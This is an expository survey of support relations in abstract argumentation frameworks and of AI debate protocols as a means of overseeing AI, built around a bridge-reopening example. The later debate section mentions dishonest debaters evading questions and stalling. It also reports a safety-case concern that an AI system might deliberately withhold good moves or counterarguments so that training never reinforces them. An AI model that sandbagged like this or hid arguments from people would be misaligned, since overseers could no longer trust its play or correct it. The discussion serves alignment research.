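Dung's frameworks can express conjunction, even though they contain no support and each attacker defeats its target without help. The definitions of defeat and acceptance supply both AND and OR. Alfano and colleagues define an argument as defeated if at least one of its attackers is accepted, which is an OR, and as acceptable if all of its attackers are defeated, which is an AND. In an attack graph without cycles, these two rules settle every argument, starting from the unattacked ones. Together, they mean that an argument is accepted exactly when each of its attackers has at least one accepted attacker of its own, which is an AND of ORs.

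Three added arguments make C need all its subclaims: F1 ("S1 fails"), F2 ("S2 fails") and F3 ("S3 fails"). All three attack C, while S1 attacks F1, S2 attacks F2 and S3 attacks F3. C is then accepted exactly when F1, F2 and F3 are all rejected, which happens exactly when S1, S2 and S3 are all accepted.

For S2, we add a single argument G, "nothing shows that the deck carries the load". G attacks S2, and both L and M attack G. One accepted attacker is enough to defeat G, so S2 needs only L or M to be accepted. In general, an AND node needs one helper argument per child, while an OR node needs one helper shared by all its children.

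Suppose that the engineer has withdrawn Y and has no model, so that Y and M are missing from the graph. The grounded extension takes four steps to compute:

1. F(∅) = {X, S1, S3}, the arguments without attackers.
2. X attacks L, the only attacker of G, so G enters.
3. G attacks S2, the only attacker of F2, so F2 enters.
4. F2 attacks C, and nothing in the set attacks F2, so the process stops at {X, S1, S3, G, F2}.

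The bridge stays shut. If the engineer does have a model, the first step gives {X, S1, S3, M}. M attacks G, so the second step adds S2. S1, S2 and S3 then defend C against its three attackers, so the third step adds C. The result is {X, S1, S3, M, S2, C}, the same as with acceptance conditions.

This also works for Nouioua's frameworks with necessities, in which an argument needs at least one member of each of several sets. One helper per set is enough, and every member of the set attacks it. *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework (Preliminary Report)* (2016) translates these frameworks into acceptance conditions of the same shape, which require that no attacker is accepted and that at least one member of every necessary set is. The translation requires that no argument both attacks and supports the same target. If *b* did both to *a*, the condition for *a* would contain *b* ∧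 ¬*b*, which is never true. A reasoner could then ignore *a* as an attacker, but would still have to answer it in the original framework.

Brewka, Dunne and Woltran (2011), in *Relating the Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks and Standard AFs*, extend the idea to every acceptance condition. They break each formula into gates with two inputs and replace each gate with a few arguments. An AND gate becomes three: one for the gate itself and two helpers that attack it, each of which is attacked by one input. The resulting attack graph has a stable extension for every model of the original framework, and the reverse. (A *model* makes every statement accepted or rejected in line with its condition.)

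They also state that the grounded extension always agrees with the grounded result of the original framework, but this is false for some formulas. If *p* is undecided, a node with the condition *p* ∨ ¬*p* is accepted in the original framework, because the formula is true either way. In the attack graph, *p* and ¬*p* are two separate undecided arguments, so the node stays undecided. AND and OR conditions in which each child occurs once do not have this problem.

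Attacks can express such dependencies, but only if we may add arguments. Brewka and colleagues give an example with three statements, any two of which can be accepted together but not all three, as with three friends and a two-seat tandem. The acceptance condition of *a* is ¬*b* ∨ ¬*c*, and the other two conditions follow the same pattern. No attack framework on these three arguments alone has the three pairs as its preferred extensions. Each pair must be conflict-free, so there can be no attacks among the three, and then a reasoner could accept all of them together.

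### What the encoding costs

The bridge graph has eight arguments and seven arrows in the version with support, and twelve arguments and eleven attacks in the attack-only version. In general, the attack-only version adds one helper argument for each child of an AND node and one for each OR node. The added size is a minor drawback. Brewka, Dunne and Woltran show that the size of their attack graph is proportional to the total length of the conditions, while naive translations grow exponentially.

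Readability is a bigger problem. Brewka, Dunne and Woltran concede that modelling with attacks alone often makes a scenario "rather opaque", and the 2017 overview calls the extra nodes "meaningless from the perspective of the application". Polberg asks that auxiliary arguments at least have a meaning that explains why they are there. "S2 fails" meets this requirement, but many nodes in the general translation do not.

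The helpers closely resemble the auxiliary arguments of Boella and colleagues, whose chain for "C deductively supports S2" has the same shape as the one from S2 through F2 to C. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex found the middle argument, "C does not support S2", hard to interpret, but it makes sense if it means "S2 fails". They also object to how the translation handles attacks, which it routes through two auxiliary arguments, "the attack is not active" and "the attack is active". These two should attack each other, they point out, but only the first attacks the second. The bridge graph can leave such pairs out. It does need a way to express OR, which Boella's chains lack because a separate middle argument for every support always yields an AND. With separate middle arguments, S2 would need both the test and the model.

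The encoding also contains moves that no debater made. When Y and M are missing, the grounded extension is {X, S1, S3, G, F2}, and nobody in the dispute ever put forward G or F2. Anyone who reads the extension as a record of who won which point has to remove them first. They also shift the burden of proof. If the engineer never mentions the steel, S3 is absent, nothing attacks F3, and C falls although the critic has not raised the matter. That is right for a claim that needs all its subclaims, and it repairs a weakness of the plain reduction, in which a lack of evidence could not defeat anything. (With circular support it goes only halfway, since the grounded extension leaves both claims undecided instead of rejecting them.)

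The graph is easy to update. Adding a fourth subclaim adds one helper and two attacks and leaves the rest unchanged. Polberg warns that some translations change a framework so much that a later change to the original means translating it all again. The reduction by secondary attacks needs no helpers, but a new support arrow can create new attacks on every claim further up the chain.

### Can a rule on the node express deductive support?

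Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex object that acceptance conditions cannot always capture a purely deductive support, in which accepting *a* requires accepting *b* but rejecting *a* leaves *b* open. Suppose that *a* supports *b* and nothing else bears on *b*. There are only four possible conditions for *b*:

- *b* is never accepted.
- *b* is accepted exactly when *a* is rejected, which is an attack.
- *b* is always accepted, so *a* makes no difference.
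- *b* is accepted exactly when *a* is, which makes the support necessary as well as deductive.

None of the four is purely deductive. If *c* also attacks *b*, the natural condition for *b* is *a* ∧ ¬*c*. The support from *a* is then necessary but not deductive, because a reasoner who accepts both *a* and *c* must reject *b*.

The objection is correct about these conditions because an acceptance condition works like a definition. It must fix the value of *b* for every combination of its parents' values, while a purely deductive support does not constrain *b* when *a* is rejected. But the objection relies on two unnecessary restrictions, that the rule must be attached to *b* and that it may mention only the arguments with arrows into *b*.

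One way around this is to put the rule in the supporter's acceptance condition. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex established a duality by which "*a* deductively supports *b*" means that *a* needs *b*, so *b* can appear in the condition for *a*. If *c* attacks *b*, the conditions are ¬*c* for *b* and *b* for *a*. Accepting *c* then rejects both, as a mediated attack would. This is easy to miss because, as the 2016 report on translations explains, acceptance conditions focus on the target of a relation, while other frameworks focus on its source.

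The other way is to let *b* depend on itself, with the condition *a* ∨ *b*. If *a* is accepted, so is *b*. If *a* is rejected, the condition reduces to *b*, so *b* can be either accepted or rejected. In the tennis example, this works better than the reduction, which left the court wet on a dry day. With the condition "rain ∨ wet court", the cautious procedure leaves both the wet court and whether to play undecided. However, semantics that exclude self-supporting claims would reject the wet court. And if *b* has an attacker, *a* needs a rule as well, since otherwise a reasoner could accept *a* and the attacker together.

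A tree of claims and subclaims needs none of this. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex agree that when a claim has two supporters, *a* and *c*, the condition *a* ∨ *c* means that either one is sufficient and at least one is required, and *a* ∧ *c* means that each is necessary and the two together are sufficient. S2 and C need exactly these two rules.

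## Do abstract support relations behave as real inferences do?

People who draw bipolar graphs choose the support arrows by judgement and usually check the results by intuition. A stricter test is to start with a theory, consisting of premises and rules of inference, then build the arguments it allows and derive the attacks and supports between them. An abstract semantics passes if it accepts the same arguments as the theory.

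### Building the arguments first

*On support relations in abstract argumentation as abstractions of inferential relations* (Prakken, 2014) runs this test with ASPIC+, a general framework for constructing arguments. An ASPIC+ argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules, which are either strict (holding without exception) or defeasible (holding in most cases). An opponent can attack an uncertain premise, the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or the use of such a rule in a particular case (an *undercut*). A ranking of the arguments determines which attacks succeed, and Dung's semantics then gives the extensions that serve as the benchmark.

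Prakken counts one argument as supporting another if it is a *subargument* of the other, meaning part of its tree. This kind of support is necessary, because an attack on any part of an argument is an attack on the whole.

The simplest abstract framework to pass the test, based on an idea of Dung and Thang, adds a support relation to an attack framework and requires only that whatever attacks a supporter also attacks the supported argument. Bipolar frameworks with only direct and secondary attacks pass too, since secondary attacks impose the same requirement. For evidential systems, Prakken lets η support every argument that has no proper subarguments, and lets the proper subarguments of every other argument jointly support that argument. He proves that the preferred extensions then match, provided that no argument both attacks and supports the same argument. But he asks what evidential systems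 offer that the simpler framework doesn't.

Bipolar frameworks with supported attacks do not behave as real inferences do. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, and Republicans usually are not. In ASPIC+, a reasoner accepts both facts about Nixon and then accepts one of the two conclusions, so there are two preferred extensions. With supported attacks, "Nixon was a Quaker" attacks "Nixon was a Republican, so he was not a pacifist". A reasoner then cannot accept both that he was a Quaker and that he was not a pacifist, although the two are consistent.

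### A counterexample from classical logic

A defender of supported attacks has an easy answer to the Nixon example. The rules there are defeasible, and supported attacks are meant for deductive support. So Prakken repeats the test with classical logic, where every inference is strict. His counterexample uses three premises of equal rank, *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*". Suppose that they come from three equally reliable colleagues:

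- *p*, "Ann worked the night shift"
- *q*, "Ben worked the night shift"
- *n*, "Ann and Ben did not both work the night shift"

Any two of these statements are consistent, but all three together are not. Leaving aside trivial consequences, each pair yields one further argument:

- *pq*, "Ann worked it and Ben worked it, so both did", attacks *n*
- *pn*, "Ann worked it and they did not both work it, so Ben did not", attacks *q*
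- *qn*, "Ben worked it and they did not both work it, so Ann did not", attacks *p*

An argument that attacks a premise also attacks every argument that uses that premise, so *pq*, *pn* and *qn* all attack one another. The stable extensions are {*p*, *q*, *pq*}, {*p*, *n*, *pn*} and {*q*, *n*, *qn*}. In each, the reasoner believes two colleagues, draws the conclusion and rejects the third colleague's claim.

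Supported attacks add conflicts between the premises themselves. Since *p* supports *pq*, which attacks *n*, there is a supported attack from *p* to *n*. Since *p* also supports *pn*, which attacks *q*, there is another from *p* to *q*. The same steps work for the other premises, so each premise attacks the other two. No extension can therefore contain any two of them, even when they come from colleagues who agree with each other.

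The full deductive reduction, which includes super-mediated attacks, does even worse. Each premise supports two arguments that attack each other, so it attacks itself. The preferred extensions are {*pq*}, {*pn*} and {*qn*}. None contains a single premise, so a reasoner may accept that Ann and Ben both worked the night shift but may not accept that Ann did.

Prakken traces the failure to arguments with several premises. Someone who rejects *pq* can keep *p* by giving up *q*. For the same reason, S1 alone does not deductively support C, "the bridge can reopen". The failure therefore comes from drawing a joint inference as separate arrows. If {*p*, *q*} collectively supports *pq*, and the other two pairs likewise support their conclusions, the bipolar set-based frameworks described earlier give the three correct preferred extensions.

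### Other ways for one argument to support another

In *A characterization of types of support between structured arguments*, Cohen, Parsons and colleagues distinguish four relations between ASPIC+ arguments that could count as support. One argument may be a subargument of another, share its conclusion, establish one of its premises, or establish one of its intermediate steps. They then ask which attacks follow from each relation and compare the results with general, deductive and necessary support. Only the subargument relation exactly matches one of these three, necessary support.

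In one of their examples, *a* usually implies *b*, and *b* strictly implies *c*. The argument from *d* refutes *b*, and the argument from *e* concludes that *c* is false. For instance, *a* could be "the forecast promised rain", *b* "it will rain", *c* "the match is off", *d* "the radar image is clear" and *e* "tickets are on sale". The benchmark accepts *a*, *d*, *e*, "it will not rain" and "the match is on". General support, with its supported and secondary attacks, does not accept "the match is on", because the forecast attacks it through an inference that the radar image has already refuted. Deductive support accepts "the match is on" but not *a*, as if a clear radar image showed that the forecast had not promised rain.

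A later result is more favorable to abstract support. In *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Prakken repeats the comparison for a version of ASPIC+ in which several arguments for one conclusion can add up. Some bipolar semantics still fail, but he finds one that correctly represents support between arguments with the same conclusion.

### When different people state the arguments

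Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex designed bipolar frameworks for debates, where no shared body of knowledge generates the arguments. They find it more natural, when a second speaker backs up what the first has said, to keep two arguments with a support arrow between them than to treat the second speaker as revising the first speaker's argument. Prakken disagrees with them in *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*.

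In Prakken's example, John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary supports this by saying that Nixon regularly attended Quaker services. Bob, who thinks Nixon was not a pacifist, could reply that Nixon only went to please his wife. It would be unfair to reject John's argument just because Mary defended it badly, but Bob's reply should also have some effect. Prakken keeps both original arguments and adds a combined one, "Nixon attended Quaker services, so he was a Quaker, so he was a pacifist". Someone who already accepts that Nixon was a Quaker can rely on John's original argument even if Mary's fails. Otherwise, they have to set John's argument aside and use the combined one, which Bob's reply defeats.

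Adding secondary attacks to the separate arguments would not be enough. These attacks would defeat John's argument whatever the listener already believed. A secondary attack through one supporter would also defeat the claim whether the supporters back different premises, which are all needed, or are alternatives for the same premise, such as the load test and the engineering model. Combining the arguments gives one version that uses the test and another that uses the model, and an attack on the test defeats only the first.

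Prakken thinks this casts doubt on purely abstract models of debate. His argument is convincing against graphs in which every support comes from a single argument, but Nouioua's frameworks with necessities distinguish the two cases while remaining abstract. Combining arguments can also produce a large number of them, since a claim needs a separate combined version for every way of choosing one test per subclaim.

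### Validating a theory or comparing readings

The test assumes that an abstract framework should give the same results as a good theory of inference. Prakken makes this standard explicit in *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. He asks how people or machines should argue, and a description of how they actually argue would not answer that question.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex hold that support has no single interpretation and that each specialised kind can have its own model, with its own implied attacks. On this view, a bipolar framework is a tool for comparing kinds of support, and a mismatch with ASPIC+ shows only that the kind being modelled is not the subargument relation. Comparing kinds is useful in practice because people rarely say which one they mean. In *Interpretations of Support Among Arguments*, Yu, Markovich and van der Torre study the case where a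 reasoner knows that one argument supports another but not in what sense.

This reply works for the Nixon example, where nobody has to read the support as deductive. It works less well for the night-shift example, because the inferences there cannot fail, and deductive support was supposed to capture such inferences. Comparing readings doesn't help someone who has chosen the deductive reading and applied it to an argument with two premises.

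### Doing without reduction

Reductions turn every support into attacks. Evidential systems and bipolar set-based frameworks instead keep the attacks as they are and change the notion of defence, letting a defender attack the evidence behind an opposing argument or something that follows from that argument. Müller and colleagues, whose semantics is described below, require the defender to attack the opposing argument itself. Under this requirement, a log without an alarm would no longer defend S2 against the claim that the gauge was faulty.

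A more modest approach keeps Dung's extensions and uses support only to choose among them. Let X ("the deck gauge was faulty") and Y ("the gauge was recalibrated") attack each other, and let a service record support Y. Ignoring the support, there are two preferred extensions, one with X and one with Y, and both contain the service record. If we choose the extension with the most supports between its members, we get the one with Y, which has one, over the one with X, which has none. This approach never rejects a supporter because its conclusion failed, but support has no effect when there is only one extension.

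In 2020, Potyka, in *Bipolar Abstract Argumentation with Dual Attacks and Supports*, objected that reductions favour attack. In his example, one argument says that schools should close to slow the spread of COVID-19. A supporter says that slowing the spread prevents a collapse of the health system. An attacker says that closures would lead parents to ask older relatives for help, which would expose a vulnerable group. The deductive reduction adds a mediated attack from the attacker to the supporter, so the attacker alone survives. A thousand undisputed supporters would all suffer the same fate. (With secondary attacks, the supporters would survive, but the proposal to close schools would still fall.)

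Potyka's labellings still mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, but use parallel rules for attack and support. In the fully symmetric version, a reasoner can accept an argument only if all its attackers are rejected, and reject it only if all its supporters are rejected. An argument with an accepted attacker must be rejected, and one with an accepted supporter must be accepted. These rules are too permissive, since they allow ten labellings of the school example, including one that rejects all three arguments for no reason.

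He therefore gives up some symmetry. In an *s-deductive* labelling, an argument can be undecided only if it has both an accepted attacker and an accepted supporter. Two arguments are *opponents* if one attacks and the other supports the same argument. A reasoner must accept an argument if its attackers and opponents are all rejected. The school example now has three labellings:

| Attacker (risk to relatives) | Supporter (health system) | Close the schools |
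|---|---|---|
| accepted | accepted | undecided |
| accepted | rejected | rejected |
| rejected | accepted | accepted |

An *m-deductive* labelling settles such conflicts by majority. An argument with more accepted supporters than accepted attackers is accepted, one with fewer is rejected, and one with equal, nonzero numbers of each is undecided. Both kinds of labelling coincide with stable semantics when a graph contains no supports. Deciding whether a labelling exists is NP-complete for both, as it is for stable extensions.

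### Comparing semantics by their principles

*A Principle-based Approach to Bipolar Argumentation* (Yu and van der Torre, 2020) checks twenty-eight semantics for bipolar argumentation against fourteen principles. Twenty-four come from six reductions, each combined with complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics. Four of the reductions add one kind of implied attack each (supported, mediated, secondary or extended). Of the other two, one adds the pair for deductive support (supported and super-mediated) and the other adds the pair for necessary support (secondary and extended). The remaining four semantics apply evidential support directly.

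The reductions differ most on two principles, closure under support and *inverse closure*, which requires an extension to contain every supporter of its members. Yu and van der Torre illustrate this with a graph shaped like the restaurant menu example, in which fish supports white wine. The reductions on the deductive side rule out fish with red wine, and those on the necessary side rule out meat with white wine.

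They report closure for the supported, mediated and deductive reductions, and inverse closure for the secondary, extended and necessary ones. The closure claim is wrong for supported attacks alone, and the printed proof covers only mediated attacks. Suppose the engineering model, M, supports S2, and a crack in the deck attacks S2. S2 attacks nothing, so there are no supported attacks, and the grounded extension contains the crack and M but not S2. Extended attacks alone do not guarantee inverse closure, for the mirror-image reason. Closure therefore depends on mediated attacks, and inverse closure on secondary attacks.

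Directionality is the principle that an argument can affect another only along a path of arrows. It divides the single-attack reductions differently. Supported and secondary attacks follow the arrows, so they satisfy directionality except under stable semantics, which violates it even in Dung's theory. Mediated and extended attacks violate it because they go against a support arrow at some point.

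In Yu and van der Torre's results, three principles do not distinguish between the reductions. All the reductions satisfy conflict-freeness, since they only add attacks. Another principle requires that adding a support never increase the number of extensions. No reduction guarantees this except under grounded semantics, which always has exactly one extension. For example, if *b* attacks *a* and *a* attacks *c*, the only preferred extension is {*b*, *c*}. Adding a support from *c* to *b* creates a secondary attack from *a* to *b*, and {*a*} becomes a second preferred extension.

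The third principle, *addition persistence*, requires an extension to remain an extension when one adds a support between two of its members. Yu and van der Torre report that every semantics satisfies it, but their own example is a counterexample for grounded semantics. Adding a support between *b* and *c* leaves every argument with an attacker, so the grounded extension changes from {*b*, *c*} to the empty set. A cautious reasoner who accepts two arguments can thus lose both by learning that one supports the other.

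Another principle, that every accepted argument has an accepted supporter, distinguishes evidential support from all the reductions, because they accept any isolated argument. *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later made a similar comparison of seven labelling-based semantics, focusing on what happens when a graph changes.

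### Rejecting an argument out of doubt

In everyday discussions, people often reject an argument because they doubt one of its premises, even when they have no counterargument. Grounded and preferred semantics don't allow this, because they require a reasoner to accept every argument that the extension defends. The semantics that Müller and colleagues proposed in February 2026 allows it, and builds on their weaker and stronger forms of closure.

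In their framework, a set of arguments supports an argument *a* if every premise of *a* occurs somewhere in the set, as a premise or as a conclusion. A *weakly coherent* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it both supports and defends. A *strongly coherent* extension must contain every argument it supports, even those it does not defend. Both definitions have an exception if the set contains information that undercuts the inference.

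Their main example has five arguments about a violin:

- *a1*: Alex says that it is a Stradivarius, so it is one.
- *a2*: It is a Stradivarius, so it is expensive.
- *a3*: A newspaper quotes Clara as saying that Anne-Sophie owns it, so Clara says so.
- *a4*: Clara says that Anne-Sophie owns it, so Anne-Sophie owns it.
- *a5*: Diego says that Hilary owns it, so Hilary owns it.

The last two attack each other, *a1* supports *a2*, and *a3* supports *a4*. Nothing attacks *a1*, so under grounded and preferred semantics a reasoner must accept it, even if they suspect that Alex knows nothing about violins. With deductive support and admissible sets, this reasoner can leave *a1* out. But deductive support also requires anyone who accepts *a3* to accept *a4*, so a reader who trusts the newspaper's quotation has to believe Clara.

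Weak coherence allows {*a3*}. The reader can believe that Clara said it and suspend judgement about who owns the violin, because {*a3*} does not defend *a4* against Diego's argument. Weak coherence still rules out {*a1*}, since *a2* has no attackers and anyone who accepts that the violin is a Stradivarius has accepted *a2*'s only premise. Strong coherence rules out {*a3*} too. Müller and colleagues prove that strong coherence coincides with deductive support whenever each argument has a single premise that no other argument uses and nothing undercuts an inference.

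Evidential systems also let a reasoner reject an unattacked argument, but the framework determines which arguments lack evidence, whereas Müller and colleagues let each reasoner decide what to doubt. They acknowledge that this is very generous, because an opponent can always doubt one more premise, and suggest adding a common ground of sentences that everyone must accept unless someone attacks them. Doubt makes no difference to a reasoner who accepts as many arguments as possible, since the largest weakly coherent extensions are exactly the preferred extensions of the attack graph.

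### Which disagreements change the verdict on the bridge?

In the second column of the table, X attacks S2. In the third, W ("the approach road is flooded") attacks C. Each case has no other attackers, and C's supporters are S1, S2 and S3.

| Semantics | If the gauge was faulty | If the road is flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary attacks | C falls | C falls, all subclaims stand |
| Selection by counting supports | C stands | C falls, all subclaims stand |
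| S-deductive labellings | C stands | C can be accepted only if W is rejected |
| M-deductive labellings | C stands | C can be accepted together with W |
| Strong coherence | C may stand | At most two subclaims can stand with W |
| Weak coherence | C may stand | All subclaims can stand with W |

Selection fails on the faulty gauge because the attack graph has only one extension, which leaves nothing to choose between. The labellings fail because C has no attackers or opponents. Reversing the arrows, so that C deductively supports its subclaims, helps only a little. X and C then become opponents, but C is accepted in two of the three s-deductive labellings. When the road is flooded, three sound subclaims outvote the flood under m-deductive labellings. Majority voting is wrong for a claim that a single obstacle can defeat, though it may suit a decision about schools.

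The coherence results for the gauge example assume that X undercuts the load test, as a faulty gauge would. One premise of C is that the deck carries the load, and a reasoner may grant this premise without an argument for it. If the critic argued instead that the deck is too weak, that argument would attack C directly, and C would fall unless someone answered it. In the flood example, the two versions disagree only if W contradicts the conclusion that the bridge can reopen. If W instead undercuts the step from the subclaims to C, both versions let all three subclaims stand with W.

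The dispute over supported attacks affects neither column, because C attacks nothing. But suppose C attacks F, "the ferry must keep running", and the gauge was faulty. With secondary attacks alone, C is rejected and F is accepted. If supported attacks are added, S1 also attacks F, and nothing attacks S1. F is then rejected because the cables are sound, even though the bridge is still shut.

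## How do AI debate protocols break a claim into subclaims?

Designers of debate protocols, much like designers of a semantics, must decide what happens to a large claim when one of its subclaims fails. Protocol designers write the answer into the rules of a game. Over time, those rules have become more explicit about what a subclaim is and who may challenge it.

### "There is" and "for all"

The debate game that Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018 has no rules about subclaims. A statement can be any sentence of moderate length, so any structure comes from the order of the moves. To study the game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that must reach its verdict in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

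Suppose Alice defends a claim, Bob attacks it, and an algorithm judges the debate. If only Alice speaks, she wins if *there is* a statement that makes the algorithm output yes. If Bob may reply, she wins if *there is* a statement such that, *for all* of Bob's replies, the algorithm outputs yes. Each further pair of moves adds another "there is" and another "for all".

"There is" amounts to an OR over everything Alice could say, and "for all" to an AND over everything Bob could reply. Suppose Alice defends S2, "the deck carries the load", and can cite either the load test or the engineering model. Bob has a sound objection to the test, because the gauge was faulty, but none to the model. The AND is therefore false for the test and true for the model, which makes the OR true. Alice wins if she cites the model, because Bob has no winning reply. If she cites the test, he wins by pointing out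 the faulty gauge, even though S2 is true.

The main theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every such problem, there is a fast judging algorithm for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already turns each of these problems into a formula with alternating "there is" and "for all". Without debaters, the same kind of algorithm could solve only problems that are easy to compute, and with one debater it could also solve those whose answers are easy to check. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

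In one example, the claim is a count of primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to some very large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names the half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge checks for primality. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. In logical terms, a total is correct if it can be divided between the halves so that both counts are correct. Alice chooses among the possible divisions, which are joined by OR, and Bob chooses between the two halves, which are joined by AND.

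### The structured protocol of 2020

In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, reported on debates between people. The debaters argued about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble melts. One of them had to defend a wrong answer. In free-text debates, this person could often dodge questions and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced a fixed format for each round:

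1. Each debater supports their position with an argument made up of two to four claims. The position and the claims together may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument. An objection can target a particular claim or the overall structure of the argument.
3. The debaters concede or challenge the objections to their own arguments. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
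4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, in which one debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. Once no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

The rules did not settle who makes the choice in step 4. As a precaution, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater make it.

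In a worked example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one objects that there are eight. The debate moves to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and then to the claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks whether "between" includes 5. If it does not, the only prime in the interval is 7, and the claim is false. If it does, the claim is true, but the argument counts 5 twice, and the honest debater can object to its structure. A copy of the dishonest debater from before the objections answers the question, so the answer cannot depend on which objection comes next. Barnes and colleagues call this *cross-examination*.

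In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described further changes. The debaters now argued about which of two answers to a question was better, because it can be unclear whether a claim such as "the King of France is bald" counts as true. The supporting claims became subquestions with answers, and the opponent could propose other answers.

The revised protocol also adds a question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" Without this question, a dishonest debater could give only correct answers that together suggested a wrong conclusion, and the honest debater would have to dispute one of them even though all were correct. With it, the honest debater can accept every answer and dispute the conclusion drawn from them.

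Another change concerned subclaims that cannot all be true. Suppose a critic knows that exactly one of S1, S2 and S3 is false, but not which one. If asked about them separately, the critic would give each a probability of 2/3. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 30% that all three are true, although the critic knows the chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore make each answer conditional on the arguer's previous answers. The critic now gives S1 a probability of 2/3, S2 a probability of 1/2 if S1 is true, and S3 a probability of 0 if S1 and S2 are both true, so the product is zero.

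Probabilities also required a new scoring method. If the honest answer is that something is 98% likely and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards the better guess will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the accuracy of the stated probabilities, with a rule that gives honest probabilities the best expected score.

Finally, a dishonest debater could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question. The new rules therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score for going deeper. If neither debater accepts the deduction, the debate ends. If one does, that debater chooses the branch, and if both do, one of them is picked at random to choose.

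### Debate moves as support and attack

Barnes and Christiano do not use argumentation frameworks, so the correspondence in this table is an interpretation of their rules.

| Move in the debate | Counterpart in a framework | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| The subclaims of one argument | A set that jointly supports the claim | {S1, S2, S3} supports C |
| An objection to one subclaim | An attack on a member of the supporting set | "The deck gauge was faulty" attacks S2 |
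| An objection to the structure, or the added question | An attack on the inference | An attack on I, "a bridge that meets these three conditions can reopen" |
| A low probability for a subclaim, given the earlier ones | A collective attack | S1 and S2 jointly attack S3 |

With collective support alone, C remains accepted when S2 is defeated. The debate rules avoid this by making the loser of the round about S2 lose the whole debate, which has the same effect as a secondary attack on C. The added question is about the flooded approach road. A critic can accept all three subclaims and still deny that the bridge can reopen, but bipolar set-based frameworks allow this objection only if I is a separate premise.

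The last row matches Nielsen and Parsons's encoding, where the attack can target any member of the set. In a debate, the order of the questions determines which subclaim is attacked, so S3 is attacked only because the engineer mentioned it last.

The rules treat every argument as an AND node. An engineer who cites both the load test and the model as subclaims for S2 could lose because of the faulty gauge, even though the model alone is enough. The engineer would be safer citing only the model, or making "the test or the model is sound" a single subclaim. A debater therefore handles an OR by choosing what to say, as in the 2018 game, and losing a debate shows only that the chosen argument failed.

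### One branch and the whole tree

Bottom-up evaluation computes a value for each claim from the values of its children. A debate instead starts at the main claim and follows one branch down to a statement that the judge can assess, and the verdict on that statement decides the debate. If the engineer and the critic end up arguing about the steel, and it turns out to be the kind specified, the judge declares that the bridge can reopen, even though the judge has not examined the cables or the deck.

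The two methods agree if every claim on the branch has the same truth value as the main claim. This requires several assumptions:

- Each claim is true exactly when its subclaims combine to make it true.
- Where one of several subclaims is enough, the defender picks a true one if there is one.
- Where all subclaims are needed, the opponent picks a false one if there is one.
- The branch ends in a statement that the judge assesses correctly.

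Suppose the main claim is true. At an AND node, all the subclaims are true, so the opponent can only pick a true one. At an OR node, at least one subclaim is true, and the defender picks a true one. The claim under discussion therefore stays true at every step. If the main claim is false, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, and the claim under discussion stays false.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet. If only S2 is false and the critic picks a subclaim at random, the debate misses the flaw two times out of three. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that the 2018 result requires Bob to determine which of Alice's subclaims is flawed, and that this may take far more computation than it took Alice to produce them. In the earlier tree of 1,024 leaves, determining the main claim's value required checking 32 well-chosen leaves.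 A debate checks only one and relies on the players' skill instead of checking the others.

A judge who follows the 2020 rules also has to interpret what the debaters leave unsaid. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest and that nobody has overlooked an obvious objection. If a debate ends early because the debaters conceded all objections, the judge should also assume that these objections were probably valid. Barnes and colleagues are fairly sure that this last instruction is wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection that has a better chance of winning. The opponent should challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding it, so debaters sometimes concede for tactical reasons.

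In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present a hypothetical argument that an AI research agent is safe. The argument also relies on debates that follow a single branch, and it requires evidence that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Buhl and colleagues worry that a system might deliberately avoid trying certain good moves, so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a counterargument that it did not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out.

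### Defeaters or decompositions?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski doubts that debate needs a tree of subclaims. Demski assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that shows a human judge why the argument is bad. If a defeater is itself misleading, it has a defeater too. The judge assesses each contribution on its merits, without having to assume that one of the debaters is honest.

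In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill. One system recommends buying a kitten. The other replies that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and recommends bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first system then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. For each convincing reply, the side that made it gains one point and the other side loses two.

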